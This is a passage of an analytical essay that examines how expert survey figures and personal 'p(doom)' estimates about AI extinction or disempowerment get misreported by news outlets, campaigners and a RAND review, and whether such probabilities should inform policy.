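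The other questions partly support "about half". The general version had a median of 5% among 149 people, so at most 74 of them answered more than 5%. Adding the 81 from the loss-of-control version gives at most 155 of 311, just under half. Grace (2022) reported that 48% of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Another 25% gave them no chance, which the slogan omits. The fraction is therefore roughly right, but the event is too narrow and the fraction is based on fewer people than Harari's readers would think.

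Sundin shows how easily the same survey could support an optimistic slogan. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to "extremely good" outcomes and a 26% chance to "on balance good" ones, so he jokingly proposes the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" His headline treats "on balance good" outcomes as paradise, which is no worse than treating disempowerment as extinction.

He also criticizes a comparison that often went with the slogan, in which half of an airplane's engineers see a 10% risk of a crash. He argues that in the case of AI, nobody has built the airplane or even drawn a blueprint. That is a good reason to doubt the 10% figure, but it isn't reassuring, because the lack of a blueprint would also make most people unwilling to board.

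Campaigners still use the 2022 result. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, correctly reports the 48% figure and the outcome it refers to. But it attributes the figure to 738 conference "attendees", when the survey went to authors, 559 of whom answered this question. By 2023 the share had fallen to 38%. The 2024 round, in which 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, better supports a claim of "half".

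### Personal estimates in September 2026

The percentages in the news in September 2026 came mostly from individuals. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him in a public post. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took his post for a communications blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market launch.

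News summaries can also misreport one person's estimate. In the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, "researchers at Anthropic" estimate a chance of more than 10% that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". In the article itself, the estimate is Hubinger's alone and covers the next decade, to about 2036. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade but is quoted without a percentage. The summary seems to have merged the two men's statements.

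Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of a disaster caused by AI. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25% and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

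Such a list has no sampling frame. It contains famous people who have stated an opinion in public, and nobody can tell how many similar researchers would have said 1%. The four numerical estimates average 38% if we use the middle of each range, or 17.5% without Yampolskiy, but neither average can be used to estimate opinion across the field.

AI Impacts published its 2024 results the same month, with a median of 10% for the general version of its question. That question covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, whereas Hubinger gave more than 10% to extinction alone within ten years. His view is therefore considerably more alarming than the median researcher's, though a reader could easily take the survey result as confirmation of his estimate. An advantage of a personal estimate over a median is that readers can ask for the reasons behind it. Hubinger also said that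 Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and people can debate that claim without agreeing on a percentage.

### An international report and some new laws

Governments treat these numbers more cautiously than headline writers do, at least in their main joint publication, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report reviews the evidence for policymakers under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its section on loss of control gives no probability. It describes disagreement among experts, some of whom find such scenarios implausible while others find them likely enough to deserve attention.

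When Bengio and colleagues cite numerical forecasts, they mostly choose ones that can be checked fairly soon. They cite a median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon compress six years of progress, such as that between 2018 and 2024, into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, which must be the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists started at 20%. Conditional forecasts like this one are more useful to a government than a single number because it can use them to decide what to watch for.

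The report presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for the broader course of AI up to 2030. They range from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The report calls all four plausible and gives none a probability.

Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision but also removes information. "Some experts" could mean 2% of the field or 60%, and surveys can at least narrow that range. Policymakers would have learned more from the share of researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, reported with the question wording and response rate, than from the statement that opinion "varies greatly".

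Recent legislation has a looser connection to expert forecasts. The Los Angeles Times describes three measures from 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. California's governor signed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to check whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The article presents these measures as part of the same wave of anxiety as Hubinger's estimate, but doesn't connect any of them to a survey. Before introducing his bill, Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies about catastrophic risks, a concern people can hold without relying on a poll.

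### A 69-year gap with the wrong definition

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is also written for decision-makers, and it misdescribes ESPAI's most puzzling result. Its summary defines HLMI almost correctly, as machines that outperform humans at every task. But a later chapter uses Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet, of a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The chapter on forecasting methods then applies this definition to ESPAI. It reports that estimates differed by "more than 69 years" depending on whether the question was about FAOL or about machines that can "carry out most human professions", a phrase ESPAI's respondents never saw.

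The wrong definition makes the gap look reasonable, because automating all jobs should take longer than automating most of them. Under ESPAI's real definition, FAOL shouldn't come later than HLMI at all, so a gap of 69 years points to a framing effect.

The summary gives a second false explanation when it says that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the questionnaire told respondents to ignore adoption. The mistake fits the review's framework, which separates when an ability first exists from when it is widely used. A government planner could conclude that researchers expect about seventy years to pass between machines being able to do all the work and employers using them.

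Sarma and colleagues list confusing distinct concepts among the faults they had to correct in the machine-written drafts, though a person could just as easily have made this error. The review's main advice, which doesn't depend on the error, is that planners treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

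### Should the probabilities inform policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They do not object to forecasting as research or to companies using it privately. But they say that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that an expert estimate such as 10% does not provide one.

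Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment to estimate the probability of extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such judgment "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can use records of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, in which the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of discussion.

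Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether forecasters can earn trust through their record on other events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. This worsens her Brier score so little that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the flaw.

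The figure of a trillion assumes that the two people forecast different events, which makes most of the difference between their scores luck. If they forecast the same events, as in a tournament, about 100,000 are enough, and only about 1,000 of those need to have a chance below 1%. The argument also concerns the difference between 1% and one in a million, while the typical ESPAI answer is 5% or 10%. Errors of that size show up quickly. If someone gives fifty events a 10% chance each and only one happens, she has very probably overestimated. The more serious difficulty is that ESPAI's respondents have no such track records in forecasting, and skill at forecasting elections or benchmarks may not carry over to extinction.

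In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace responds to critics in general and defends the use of researchers' guesses. She argues that the survey disproves the idea that nobody in AI is worried, and this argument holds up well. In 2023, about 1,230 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even if all the researchers who didn't answer would have said zero, those 1,230 or so would be nearly 7% of the 18,459 people contacted. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without changing their position, since a widespread worry can still be mistaken. The worry is a reason to investigate the danger, as Grace recommends.

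Grace also argues that every policy already rests on a guess, which is true but proves less. A government that leaves AI unregulated is implicitly betting that the danger is small or that regulation wouldn't help, and it is better to state that bet openly. It doesn't follow that the median of a survey is a good replacement. Grace claims only that well-informed people's guesses are often better than a decision-maker's unstated one, and nobody can show that this is true for extinction.

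How much the disagreement between forecasts matters depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If the rule costs $10 billion, it is worth having as long as the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster in the tournament (0.38%) and the median ESPAI respondent would both support it, so the government doesn't need to know which of them is right. If the rule costs $500 billion, the threshold is 5%, and the decision depends on differences that the surveys can't resolve.

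A year's output is a very low estimate of the loss from human extinction. But if the estimate is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance would justify almost any expense, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for better reasons becomes more persuasive. The example also assumes that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth. ESPAI had no question about that, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who knows the chance of an event still knows little about whether a particular action would change it.

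Narayanan and Kapoor's appeal to legitimacy relies on the liberal principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that builds a dangerous system exposes others to a risk they never agreed to, and liberal states routinely restrict that kind of conduct, so inaction needs a justification too.

Aryeh Englander made a related objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. He argued that if the estimates are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. He agreed with their practical advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. California's registry of auditors would probably fit that advice, because it is useful even if AI causes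 only ordinary harms. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to defend to someone who puts the danger at 0.1% than to someone who puts it at 10%.
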